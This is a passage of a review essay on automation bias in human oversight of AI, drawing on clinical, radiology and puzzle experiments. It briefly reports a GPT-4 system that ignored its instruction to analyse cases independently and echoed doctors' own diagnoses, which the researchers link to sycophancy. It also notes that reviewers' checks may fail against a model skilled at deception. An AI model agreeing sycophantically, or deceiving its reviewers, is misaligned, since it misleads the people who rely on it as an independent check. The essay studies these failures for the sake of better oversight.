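|---|---|
| Recommendation | 0.19 lower |
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 lower |
| Recommendation and tools for exploring other interpretations | 0.21 lower |
| Hypothesis-driven support | 0.09 lower, not statistically significant |

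Participants who saw a recommendation therefore said yes on weaker evidence, but their accuracy was about the same, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the change. The groups given a plain recommendation or an explanation also lowered their criterion further between the first ten puzzles and the last ten.

The tools for exploring other interpretations made almost no difference once a recommendation was on screen (0.21 versus 0.19). The students in Skitka's study showed no bias when they could see both answers, but they had also read how reliable each source was.

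A lower criterion can make people more accurate if they start out very reluctant to say yes, although Benk and Miller treat the lower criterion as a bias that makes people worse at overseeing AI. People without AI were very reluctant, with an estimated baseline criterion of 1.16, the same as the invented participant's. If her criterion falls by 0.34 and her sensitivity stays the same, she says yes to about 37 percent of present themes and 10 percent of absent ones. With equal numbers of each, her accuracy rises from 60 to about 64 percent.

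Whether it would help elsewhere depends on how common real cases are and how much harm each type of error does. An investigator searching thousands of files for one suspect needs a strict criterion, because even a small false alarm rate would implicate many innocent people. A doctor screening for a treatable disease may prefer a looser one.

A lower criterion can also come from copying. Suppose the same participant keeps her strict standard but copies the AI's answer in one puzzle out of five, and the AI answers yes for 70 percent of present themes and 30 percent of absent ones. Her hit rate becomes 34 percent and her false alarm rate 10 percent. Her criterion falls by 0.31, while her accuracy rises only from 60 to 62 percent. That resembles the published result, although she has not relaxed her standard on any puzzle she judged herself. Researchers could separate the two explanations by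 analyzing puzzles where the AI answered no, because only a looser standard would produce more yes answers there.

The advantage of hypothesis-driven support over a plain recommendation is less certain than the word "significant" suggests. The criterion fell by 0.09 with hypothesis-driven support and by 0.19 with a plain recommendation, each with a standard error of 0.06. If the difference has a similar standard error, the 0.10 gap could be due to chance. The 0.25 gap between hypothesis-driven support and a recommendation with an explanation is much clearer. Participants with hypothesis-driven support also took 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those with a plain recommendation, and were no more accurate.

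Benk and Miller's claim that experts are just as susceptible as novices goes well beyond their data. The participants were members of the public, and the "experts" were those who knew more about this type of puzzle. Greater knowledge predicted higher sensitivity but not a different criterion. The claim, however, is about how far a recommendation shifts the criterion, and testing it would require comparing that shift between people who know a lot and people who know little. Benk and Miller call for studies with expert populations.

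The experiment also gave participants the hypothesis to judge, so they never had to think of a theme themselves. It is evidence that people require less support for a recommended answer, which is one sign of the loss of independent hypotheses, but it didn't test whether they think of fewer answers.

### Where mammogram readers look

Another sign of automation bias is that reviewers seek less information, which eye tracking can measure. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British breast screening program, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers interpreted 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with commercial AI software that scored suspicious areas from 0 to 100 and marked those that scored at least 10. The researchers deliberately included many mammograms that the software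 had got wrong. The software had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and falsely marked 14 of the 20 mammograms without cancer.

Of the 14 cancers that the software missed, readers found a median of 71 percent (about ten) without AI and 39 percent (five or six) with it. Their eyes also rested on slightly fewer spots with AI, at 0.44 fixations per second compared with 0.47 without it.

*Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports the researchers' conclusion that readers missed cancers because they searched less when the AI failed to highlight the right area. The change in fixations looks too small to explain so many misses. It amounts to less than one fixation in a 25-second reading, while the number of cancers found fell by almost half. The lost fixation could matter if it would have landed on the cancer, but an average rate for the whole image doesn't show where readers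 stopped looking. The missing mark may also have raised readers' threshold for recall, as Alberdi and colleagues suggested, which wouldn't require any change in eye movements.

When the software displayed false marks, the share of healthy women whom readers correctly cleared rose from 21 to 39 percent. Automation bias predicts the opposite, that readers would follow the marks and recall more of these women. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one normal mammogram in which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI. Only two did so with the software, although it displayed three false marks. Those marks had low scores (35, 35 and 10 out of 100), which may have reassured readers.

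If readers became generally more reluctant to recall anyone the second time, they would also miss more cancers and make fewer needless recalls. The experiment can't rule this out, because every reader worked without AI first and no group read the images twice without it. However, readers' fixations changed only when the AI was wrong. A general change between the two rounds should have affected the other images too, so this result points to the AI as the cause.

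Reviewers who search less can also be more accurate. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* summarizes an experiment by Gommers and colleagues (*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*) in which 12 radiologists read mammograms with and without AI. With AI, they spent more time on the areas containing lesions, covered less of the breast, and were more accurate. In the summarizing paper's own pilot study with chest X-rays, readers took longer when marks were on the screen, and their gaze changed in a different way. The effect on search seems to depend on the display and the type of image.

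The unmarked cancers are the closest parallel for people who monitor AI agents through automatic flags. A monitor may read an unflagged log almost as thoroughly as before and still judge a suspicious action more leniently because no flag appeared. Recording how long she spends on each log would not reveal this leniency. The size of the drop applies less well to AI monitoring, because the set contained so many of the software's errors.

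### Doctors who made longer lists with a language model

*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that AI can add hypotheses. Twenty American specialists in internal medicine diagnosed 302 difficult published cases, with two specialists reading each case. Each first listed three to ten possible diagnoses without help. One then revised the list using search engines and medical references, while the other used AMIE, a Google language model adapted for diagnosis, and could also use those resources.

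The unaided lists averaged 6.4 diagnoses, compared with 6.9 after searching and 7.6 after using AMIE. Other specialists, who knew the outcome of each case, more often judged that the AMIE lists contained every reasonable candidate. Doctors added the right diagnosis to 73 lists after using AMIE and to 37 after searching.

Going by the published counts, the AMIE group started behind, with the right diagnosis on 31 percent of its first lists, compared with 36 percent in the search group. These shares rose to 52 and 44 percent, a gain of about 21 points with AMIE and 8 with search. When only the top diagnosis on each list counted, the groups ended almost equal, at 25.2 percent with AMIE and 24.3 percent with search. The model mainly helped doctors to consider the right diagnosis, and was less help in choosing it.

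McDuff and colleagues also report what happened when doctors worked without the model, which most studies of right-to-wrong switches do not. The right diagnosis disappeared from 11 lists after doctors used AMIE and from 12 after they searched without it. These were about 12 and 11 percent of the lists that had the right diagnosis at first, so doctors dropped right answers about as often without the model.

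These results seem to conflict with the behavior of the pilots in Case 1, who looked no further than the computer's route. One reason is that the pilots saw a single answer, while AMIE's suggested opening question asked for the ten most likely diagnoses. A single diagnosis makes the search seem finished, whereas a doctor who sees ten has reason to compare them, and each may bring related conditions to mind.

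The order also differed, because every doctor wrote a list before seeing AMIE's. The experiment therefore can't show which diagnoses doctors would not have thought of if they had seen AMIE's list first. AMIE alone had the right diagnosis among its ten in 59 percent of cases, more than the doctors who used it, and the researchers suggest that doctors stayed too close to their original lists.

A longer list is also not necessarily more independent. Suppose a model's list contains the right diagnosis in 59 of 100 cases, and two groups of doctors each produce lists that contain it in 52. (The doctors' figures are invented.) The first group's lists contain the right diagnosis in eight cases where the model's list does not, and the second group's in only one. Both groups' lists are equally good on their own, but someone who reads the doctors' list alongside the model's will find the right diagnosis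 in 67 cases with the first group and 60 with the second.

McDuff and colleagues don't report how many right answers came from doctors when AMIE had missed them, so their results don't show which group their doctors resembled. At most 11 of the 302 cases could have lost a right answer that only the doctor had, which is encouraging. But the cases were diagnostic puzzles that came with all the necessary clues. A doctor who begins with a patient has to decide what to ask, and that is when a hypothesis is most useful. The size of the benefit is also out of date, because AMIE was built on PaLM 2, a model that Google has since replaced.

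A list of options can still leave out an important possibility. In *Weasel*, Hayes, Larson and Ravinder describe software that lists what an enemy force might do next. They had observed that even expert military analysts working without such software sometimes overlooked relevant possibilities, while others fixed on an assumption and forgot to question it when the situation changed. Weasel generates possibilities that fit the analyst's assumptions, so it can fill gaps in her list but won't correct a false assumption behind it. It also doesn't help her identify unlikely but dangerous moves. Layton and colleagues proposed showing pilots several routes, but they similarly worried that a pilot might fix on those routes and miss a better one.

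### When many reviewers see the same suggestion

When an organization has several reviewers, one may think of an answer that another misses. This protection weakens if they all saw the same recommendation. Suppose three investigators each have a 30 percent chance of thinking of the right suspect. If their ideas are independent, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 percent. If they always think alike, it is only 30 percent. Each investigator's own chance is the same in both cases, so a study that tests reviewers one at a time wouldn't detect the loss.

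The flight-planning experiment provides some direct evidence of this. In Case 1, nine of the ten pilots who saw a suggestion chose the same route, as did nine of the ten who could request one, while the sketchers' choices varied. The sketchers' routes were also much more varied in Case 3. In Case 1, a second pilot with the same software would usually have agreed with the first, so their agreement would have been weak evidence that the route was safe. However, one sketcher in Case 3 went east around the entire storm, which took 24 percent more fuel than a reasonable western route.

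Two experiments have measured how language models affect the variety of ideas in creative work. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, asked about 300 people to write very short stories. Some could get one story idea from a language model, some could get up to five, and the rest got none. Readers rated the stories by writers with access to AI ideas as more creative on average, but those stories were also more alike. In *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation* (2024), Anderson, Shah and Kreminski compared ChatGPT with another creativity aid in a study of 36 people. Participants produced more ideas, and more detailed ones, with ChatGPT, but their ideas were less distinct from those of other participants.

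The second result shows how a model could give each doctor a fuller list of diagnoses, as in McDuff and colleagues' experiment, while reducing the number of different diagnoses considered across a whole department or hospital. This could happen because every doctor's additions come from the same model. McDuff and colleagues couldn't test this because only one doctor used AMIE on each case.

Creative tasks are an imperfect guide to reviewing because stories have no right answer and variety helps make a collection of them good. When doctors converge on a correct diagnosis, their agreement is an improvement. Convergence does harm when the model's list lacks the right answer, as AMIE's did in 41 percent of these difficult cases. An experiment on reviewers would have to give several people the same case and count how many different correct answers they supply when the system offers none.

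## Experiments that change the order of work or the form of advice

If seeing an algorithm's answer keeps reviewers from thinking of others, an organization could have them write down their own answer first. Researchers have tested this in several trials. They have also tested systems that give evidence for more than one answer, comment on the reviewer's own answer, or warn the reviewer when a recommendation looks unreliable. Several of these remedies made people agree less often with wrong advice, but only a few made them more accurate overall, partly because people who resist wrong advice tend to resist correct advice too.

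### Answering before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing is a procedure that makes people think before they rely on advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared three versions. Some participants gave an answer, then saw the AI's suggestion and could revise their answer. Others waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third group saw it only if they clicked a button.

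The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals. They had to pick out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a replacement that had fewer but tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to replace.

| | All questions | Questions the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
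| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing cut agreement with it from 64 to 48 percent, but participants still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. These averages imply that when the AI was right, participants answered about 72 percent of questions correctly if they saw its suggestion at once and about 67 percent with forcing. The correct answers lost on these questions roughly offset those gained when the AI was wrong.

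The three versions did not differ significantly from one another, so a 30-second pause may help as much as writing down an answer. Buçinca and colleagues expected people to form their own hypothesis during the pause. But participants chose from a menu of about ten ingredients, so they never had to think of one themselves.

Buçinca and colleagues also concluded that forcing mostly helps people who enjoy hard thinking, but this depends on the measure. On questions the AI got wrong, these people's accuracy on the full task, which included choosing a replacement ingredient, rose from 2 to 11 percent, while the others' rose from 3 to 6 percent. Accuracy in picking the ingredient to replace rose almost equally in the two groups, from 8 to 29 percent among people who enjoy hard thinking and from 9 to 26 percent among the others.

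*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested professionals on their usual work. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of chest disease. Eleven saw the AI's flags together with the image, and eight recorded their own findings before the flags appeared. The first group reported 71 percent of the findings the AI flagged, and the second group reported 65 percent.

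Answering before seeing the AI's flags seems to have made radiologists less likely to agree with them, whether the flags were right or wrong. Fogliato and colleagues looked separately at the findings on which radiologists usually agree. When radiologists answered first, their accuracy on these findings was higher where the AI was wrong (66 versus 62 percent) and lower where it was right (94 versus 96 percent). Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, but even a small loss could outweigh the gain because the AI was right far more often than it was wrong.

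Overall accuracy was 90 percent for the radiologists who answered first and 91 percent for the others. Accuracy is a weak measure here because only 7 percent of the possible findings were present, so a radiologist who reported nothing on any image would have scored 93 percent.

The radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of 10,560 judgments, and only 5 percent of those where they had disagreed with the AI. They were also less likely than the others to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Writing an answer down made them so unlikely to change it that the AI hardly affected the result, which defeats the purpose of having an AI that is often right.

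### When the second opinion copies the first

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) varied when doctors used a language model. Seventy American doctors had an hour for up to six written cases. For each case, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, chose a final diagnosis and proposed next steps. Twenty-seven doctors saw the analysis of a customized GPT-4 before they answered. The other 43 answered first using ordinary references, pasted the case and their answers into the system, and then kept or revised what they had written.

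Doctors averaged 75 percent without AI, 82 percent when they saw the AI second and 85 percent when they saw it first. The AI alone averaged 87 percent. The 3-point difference between the two orders had an interval of −1.7 to 7.6, and Everett and colleagues had planned for enough cases to detect a 10-point difference, so their result doesn't rule out a modest effect of order. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (interval 1.1 to 16).

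The 75 percent is the score of the doctors who answered first, before they saw the AI's analysis. Their later gain of 7 points may come partly from taking a second look, since no group revised its answers without AI. After seeing the analysis, these doctors scored higher on the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lower in 12.

Everett and colleagues later analyzed a sample of 58 cases, half from each order of work. The AI's list of five diagnoses included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 percent of cases when its input contained her answers, and in 3 percent when it did not. So in nearly half of the cases where the AI was supposed to give a second opinion, it offered at most two diagnoses that the doctor had not already named.

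*From Tool to Teammate* (2025), a preprint by Everett and colleagues, quotes their instruction that the model finish an independent analysis before considering the doctor's answers. The model did not reliably follow this instruction. The researchers relate this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users.

A copied opinion can look like confirmation. Suppose, using invented figures, that a doctor's diagnosis has a 70 percent chance of being right, and an independent AI would agree with 80 percent of right diagnoses and 20 percent of wrong ones. Its agreement then raises the chance to 90 percent. If the AI has seen her diagnosis and agrees with 95 percent of right ones and 80 percent of wrong ones, its agreement should raise the chance only to 73 percent. A doctor who can't tell the two kinds of agreement apart will be too confident.

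The sample was small and Everett and colleagues hadn't planned the analysis in advance, but a gap between 48 and 3 percent is hard to attribute to chance. Software could prevent the problem by showing the AI the doctor's answers only after it has analyzed the case. Similarly, if an engineer mentions her own theory when she asks an AI agent to investigate a crash, the agent may repeat it back with supporting detail.

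### A heart-sound classifier that failed

Answering first should be most useful when a system that used to work starts to fail. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated such a failure in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. Their 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper calls them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students and 19 were doctors still in training.

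Participants read that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation. In the experiment, its recommendations were right 90 percent of the time in the first ten recordings, then 60, 50 and finally 0 percent. For the last ten recordings, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong. Half of the participants classified each sound before seeing the recommendation, and the other half saw the recommendation first.

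Accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. In the last block, participants who answered before seeing the recommendation were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw it first. A rough 95 percent interval for that 12.5-point gap, based on the spread of scores, runs from about −2 to 27 points. The trial is therefore good evidence that answering first did not help these reviewers, but only weak evidence that it made them less accurate.

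The participants who answered first kept their ability to hear murmurs. Their first answers were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, even with the mismatched pictures. After they saw the recommendations, their accuracy dropped below that level in each of the last three blocks, so they were changing some of their own correct answers to wrong ones.

This may have been reasonable, given what they had read about the AI. Suppose a doctor working alone classifies 75 percent of heart sounds correctly (an invented figure) and believes that the AI gets 96 percent right. If their errors are unrelated, then in 100 recordings only the AI will be right about 24 times, and only the doctor will be right about three times. The AI is therefore right in 89 percent of their disagreements, so she should switch to its answer when they differ. If the AI's accuracy has fallen to 50 percent, it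 is right in only a quarter of their disagreements, and she should keep her own answer.

She needs a reason to doubt the 96 percent, and the number of disagreements could give her one. In this example, she and the AI disagree on 27 of 100 recordings when it works as promised and on 75 when it is always wrong. Yet only six of the 48 participants reported on their own that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed the decline, including eight who had given their own answers first. Participants' confidence in their own first answers dropped faster than their trust in the AI, which suggests that some blamed themselves for the disagreements.

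A hospital that stored doctors' first answers could count their disagreements with the algorithm for them, so a first answer would be useful even if the doctor later abandoned it. Schlicker and colleagues similarly suggest that hospitals and developers should monitor for malfunctions, since they can see patterns across many patients.

The heart-sound task had only two possible answers, so it tested only whether reviewers keep a hypothesis they already have. In a task with many possible answers, writing one down before seeing the AI's could still help a doctor think of a diagnosis that the AI's answer would have kept them from considering.

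### Evidence for several answers

Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025), in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, argue that a reviewer who receives a finished answer has to reason backward, checking whether the evidence fits the conclusion instead of asking what the evidence points to. In their view, answering first leaves this main problem in place, because the reviewer still has to make sense of the machine's conclusion after the fact and may now also be anchored to her own. They ran no experiment to test this. The veterinary radiologists revised only 5 percent of their disagreements, which is consistent with anchoring to their own answers.

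Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes hypothesis-driven support, in which the software shows evidence for and against several answers and recommends none. Miller accepts that recommendations may still be the best approach in some settings, such as making decisions at scale. An office that processes thousands of routine payments a day couldn't have an official weigh the evidence on each one.

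One way to build such a system uses the weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio from the earlier example:

weight of evidence for h = ln [P(finding if h is true) / P(finding if h is false)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative one counts against it, and zero means the finding doesn't help. In the earlier example, 90 percent of patients with early beats and 20 percent of those with atrial fibrillation felt single thumps. If those are the only two possibilities, single thumps have a weight of ln(90/20), or 1.5, for early beats and −1.5 for atrial fibrillation. Fluttering is equally common in both groups, so its weight is 0, and a doctor who sees that zero knows not to count fluttering as support for either diagnosis.

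*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool of this kind that uses photographs of skin to show evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested the weight-of-evidence approach in *Towards the New XAI*. Participants who used it made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than those who saw a recommendation or only an explanation. They also ignored the AI somewhat more often when it would have helped. The gain in accuracy is not well established, since Benk and Miller's later puzzle experiment found none.

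Whether the design preserves independent alternatives depends on whether the doctor or the system supplies the hypotheses. If the system's list includes early beats, that hypothesis came from the system, and every doctor in the hospital sees the same list. If the list omits them, the doctor may overlook them for the same reason that mechanics overlooked branches missing from a fault tree. If the system asked her to enter her own candidates before it showed evidence, she would still be generating hypotheses herself, though it couldn't show evidence for a diagnosis that neither she nor the system had listed.

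### Comments on the reviewer's own answer

A critiquing system comments on the reviewer's answer after the reviewer enters it. For example, if a doctor reading an ECG enters "atrial fibrillation", the system points out a small wave before each heartbeat, which contradicts that diagnosis. Unlike a printed diagnosis, this requires her to produce an answer, and if the system doesn't suggest an alternative, she has to think of the next candidate herself.

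Everett and colleagues built on earlier medical systems of this kind, but theirs also gave its own diagnoses. It combined the doctor's and the AI's answers in one table, which labeled each diagnosis as coming from the doctor, the AI or both, and listed evidence for and against it. The labels keep the doctor's own ideas visible, including those the AI didn't suggest. However, the system failed to produce the table in about 10 percent of the cases where doctors answered first.

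Their trial can't show how much the comments helped, because doctors who received them also saw the AI's own list. To find out, researchers would have to compare doctors who receive only comments with doctors who receive only a list. The copying problem is also likely to matter here, because an AI that tends to agree with the doctor it is criticizing will miss the doctor's errors.

### Arguments for both answers

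In AI safety, "scalable oversight" refers to methods that would let people check AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested a simple one, in which reviewers read an argument for each possible answer. The participants knew little about the subjects and knew that the model they were judging was usually right, so their position was closer to that of people who oversee AI agents than the position of participants in most medical trials.

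In the first experiment, 192 online participants each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Everyone gave a first answer, questioned a language model in a chat and then gave a final answer. The model's answer was right for three of each participant's four questions. Before the chat, half of the participants read a language model's argument for each of the two possible answers.

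Participants began at 55 percent accuracy, barely better than guessing. They finished at 73 percent with the two arguments and 69 percent without them, a difference that could be due to chance. They would have scored 75 percent by accepting the model's answer every time.

The arguments did make people more cautious. During the experiment, participants who read them roughly tripled their odds that the model was right, on average, while the others multiplied theirs by about five. Someone who started out undecided would have finished 74 percent sure that the model was right after reading the arguments, and 83 percent sure without reading them.

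This caution had benefits and drawbacks. When the model was wrong, participants who had read both arguments were more accurate, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison. Across all the questions, these participants' probability estimates were further from the truth. Being less sure of a model that is right three times out of four often means being less sure of the right answer.

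Participants gave the right answer to 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong. In 40 of these cases, their questions had led the model to contradict itself, or they had pieced the answer together from its responses. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions probably won't work on a model that is consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

The second experiment gave reviewers far more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Before they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, they all recorded how confident they were. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to help check its answer.

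The list didn't make the freelancers more accurate. Those who had it were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for those without it and 75 percent for the model's own answers. After twenty minutes of research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong, as one would expect from the argument about backward reasoning.

A checklist based on a finished answer tends to direct the reviewer to points the answer already covers. For example, one published checklist for a translation into Lojban gave high priority to looking up single words that the model had already discussed, and low priority to considering whether a better translation might exist.

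### Warnings and explanations

A warning can mark the recommendations that deserve a closer look. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the follow-up to Qazi and colleagues' trial, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a colored traffic light. The rating was an average across three language models from different families.

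Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95 percent interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the entire gain came from the three cases with errors, the gain on those cases would be about 15 points. The score covers several parts of reasoning, so it doesn't show whether the physicians thought of more diagnoses or only dropped the wrong one.

The planted errors may have made the traffic light look better than it would be in practice, because other models working on the same case could probably detect them. A model's own mistakes often occur in hard cases, and other models trained on similar data may make the same mistakes. The light would then be green, and the physician would have more reason to accept a wrong diagnosis than if there were no light. A fair test would use errors that the models made themselves.

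General warnings are easier to provide than case-by-case ratings, but they don't help the reviewer choose which cases to check. In the hiring experiment mentioned earlier, *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) found that a warning about system errors made participants check more and think better of their own decisions. Their higher opinion doesn't show that they chose better applicants.

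In the meal experiment, participants who saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation found the right ingredient in only 8 percent of the questions that the AI got wrong. Explanations are supposed to let reviewers judge for themselves whether the AI is right. Buçinca and colleagues had no group that saw the suggestion without an explanation, so the explanation may not have caused the participants' errors, but it didn't prevent them.

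*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) cites a Stanford University analysis of when explanations help. The reviewer must find it easier to use the explanation than to do the task without it, as in the maze study described earlier, and must have a good enough reason to make the effort. An official who has to clear 200 files a day may have no reason to check an explanation, even if checking it takes only ten seconds.

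Even an explanation that meets both conditions usually concerns a single answer, so it can help the doctor reject a diagnosis without suggesting another. Miller lists contrastive explanations among the techniques that hypothesis-driven support could use. These explain why the system chose one answer over another, so they at least include an alternative.

### What the remedies cost

The table compares the remedies by the extra time they took and their effects on overall accuracy and agreement with wrong advice. "No clear change" means that the difference could be due to chance.

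| Remedy | Extra time per case | Overall accuracy | Agreement with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive forcing (Buçinca and colleagues) | 30 seconds in the version with a wait | No clear change | Lower |
| Answering first (Fogliato and colleagues) | None, at about 190 seconds either way | No clear change | Slightly lower, possibly by chance |
| Answering first (Everett and colleagues) | 57 seconds, or 92 among doctors who followed instructions | No clear change overall, lower on final diagnosis and next steps | Not measured |
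| Answering first (Schlicker and colleagues) | Not reported | No clear change overall | No lower |
| Evidence without a recommendation (Le and colleagues) | About 20 seconds in Benk and Miller's puzzles | Higher, but not in Benk and Miller's puzzles | Lower reliance on the AI |
| Arguments for both answers (Recchia and colleagues) | Not reported separately | No clear change | Lower |
| Accuracy rating and traffic light (nudge trial) | Not reported | Higher | Not reported separately |

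None of these trials shows that a remedy made reviewers think of more answers. Everett and colleagues came closest because they had doctors list diagnoses, but they required three from every doctor, so the trial could not test whether the number increased. Having reviewers answer before they see the recommendation does guarantee that at least one answer is their own, and most review procedures lack that guarantee.

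Surprisingly, the veterinary radiologists who answered before seeing the flags took no longer than those who saw them at once. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the second group may have spent more time considering the flags. Times also varied widely between radiologists, from about one minute per image to more than six, so a sample of 19 may have been too small to detect a difference.

Whether answering first is worth an extra 92 seconds per case depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose the AI is wrong in 10 percent of cases and answering first lets doctors catch one more of every ten errors. That prevents one error per 100 cases and takes 9,200 seconds, or about two and a half hours. The time is worth spending to prevent a missed heart disorder, but not a misfiled expense claim. The calculation assumes that doctors who answer first reject no more right answers than before, and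 the trials give reason to doubt that.

### Habits formed by direct answers

A remedy's success in a single session may matter less than the habits reviewers form over months. In *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration*, Spatola (2024) compared three kinds of help from a chatbot: instructions for the task, the answer, or both.

In his 2026 essay, Spatola writes that people relied more on the system over time when it gave them direct answers. When it later gave wrong guidance, they were worse at noticing even obvious errors. If this holds in workplaces, a reviewer's ability to catch errors depends partly on the form of the advice she received earlier. A hospital that shows doctors a diagnosis only on easy tracings could still weaken their reading of hard ones.

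Instructions leave more of the thinking to the reviewer than direct answers do. A doctor who reads "check for a small wave before each beat" still has to name the rhythm, while one who reads "atrial fibrillation" can stop there. But the direct answer saves time immediately, and its harm appears only when the system fails, so a hospital that compared the two formats for a week while the system was working well would probably choose the direct answer.

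## Evidence from deployed systems and from surveys of their users

Most of the experiments described so far lasted no more than a few hours, and the participants knew they were being studied. Organizations that use these systems every day have records of thousands of decisions by people doing their ordinary jobs. A common figure from such records is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the reviewer's decision matches the system's recommendation. A high rate alone doesn't show whether the system is accurate or reviewers have stopped thinking for themselves.

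Suppose a system is right in 95 of 100 cases. A perfect reviewer accepts those 95 and rejects the other five, so her agreement rate is 95 percent. A reviewer who rejects five cases at random has the same rate but catches, on average, only one error in 20. A reviewer who accepts everything has a rate of 100 percent, just five points higher. To tell these reviewers apart, an organization has to know which recommendations were wrong and how often each reviewer accepted them. Even that won't show whether a reviewer has stopped forming her own hypotheses.

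### Clinicians who choose from an AI's list

The largest set of agreement data comes from K Health, an American company that offers medical visits by text and video. A chat program asks the patient about 25 questions over five minutes. The clinician then sees a summary and a ranked list of up to five possible diagnoses (usually two or three), talks to the patient and records a diagnosis. Zeltzer, Herzog and colleagues analyzed 102,059 of these visits in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Virtual Primary Care* (2023). Clinicians chose a diagnosis from the AI's list in 84.2 percent of the visits and the AI's top diagnosis in 60.9 percent.

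Most clinical records lack a comparison with people who didn't see the AI's answer, but Zeltzer and colleagues obtained one for a sample of 220 visits. Three other clinicians diagnosed these patients from the chat interview, without seeing the AI's list or the treating clinician's answer. Their diagnoses were on the list in 82, 85 and 90 percent of cases, compared with 84 percent for the treating clinicians, who had seen the list. The researchers infer that the treating clinicians did not rely too much on the AI.

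The comparison is useful, but it doesn't rule out that the list influenced the treating clinicians. They had also talked to the patient, and what they learned should sometimes have led them to a diagnosis that wasn't on the list. Suppose these conversations would have led them to an unlisted diagnosis in 25 percent of visits if they had never seen the list, and that seeing it changed their choice to a listed one in 9 percent of visits. They would then have agreed with the list in 84 percent of visits, which is the observed rate. The three reviewers weren't fully independent of the AI either. The chat program uses a simplified version of the AI's predictions to choose its questions, so the reviewers worked from evidence that the software had selected.

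The researchers also found that clinicians who had been on the platform longer agreed with the AI about as often as newer ones, which they took as further reassurance. But the result would be the same if everyone deferred to the AI equally. K Health funded the study and had paid seven of its eight authors.

Better evidence about independent alternatives comes from the 16,083 visits (15.8 percent) in which the clinician recorded a diagnosis that the AI had not supplied. Kueper (2023), in *Complexities and Questions Toward Artificial Intelligence for Diagnostic Support*, looked at 71 of the less common diagnoses and found 12 that the AI never suggested. Clinicians in routine practice therefore do still think of diagnoses that the screen doesn't show, but it is not possible to tell from the records how many more they would have thought of without the list. A visit counts as agreement even if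 the patient had a condition that was not on the list and the clinician settled for one that was.

Agreement also varied widely by condition. When clinicians diagnosed a bladder infection, the AI had listed it 98.9 percent of the time, compared with 42.4 percent for dermatitis and 32.9 percent for asthma. Kueper notes that the conditions with high agreement are generally easier for people to diagnose. These rates use the clinician's final diagnosis as the reference, so if the AI and the clinician both mistook a kidney infection for a bladder infection, the visit would raise the rate for bladder infections.

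Zeltzer and colleagues excluded 9,946 visits that ended in a nonspecific code, such as one for a symptom, and 5,790 in which the clinician recorded more than one diagnosis. They did so because agreement is hard to define in such visits. But some of these clinicians may have been keeping several explanations open, which is the most important behavior to count when studying lost hypotheses.

The systematic review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* (Ba Srada, Bawazir and colleagues, September 2026) classifies the 84.2 percent as agreement rather than accuracy, because clinicians could see the AI's list before they decided.

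### Disagreement is also hard to read

The rate at which physicians agree with an AI doesn't prove whether they deferred to it or thought independently. Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, examined 461 visits at an online urgent care clinic that used K Health's system. The physician's decisions matched the AI's in 56.8 percent of visits. This is lower than the 84.2 percent in the earlier study partly because a match required the same type of diagnosis, the same drugs and doses, and the same types of test and referrals.

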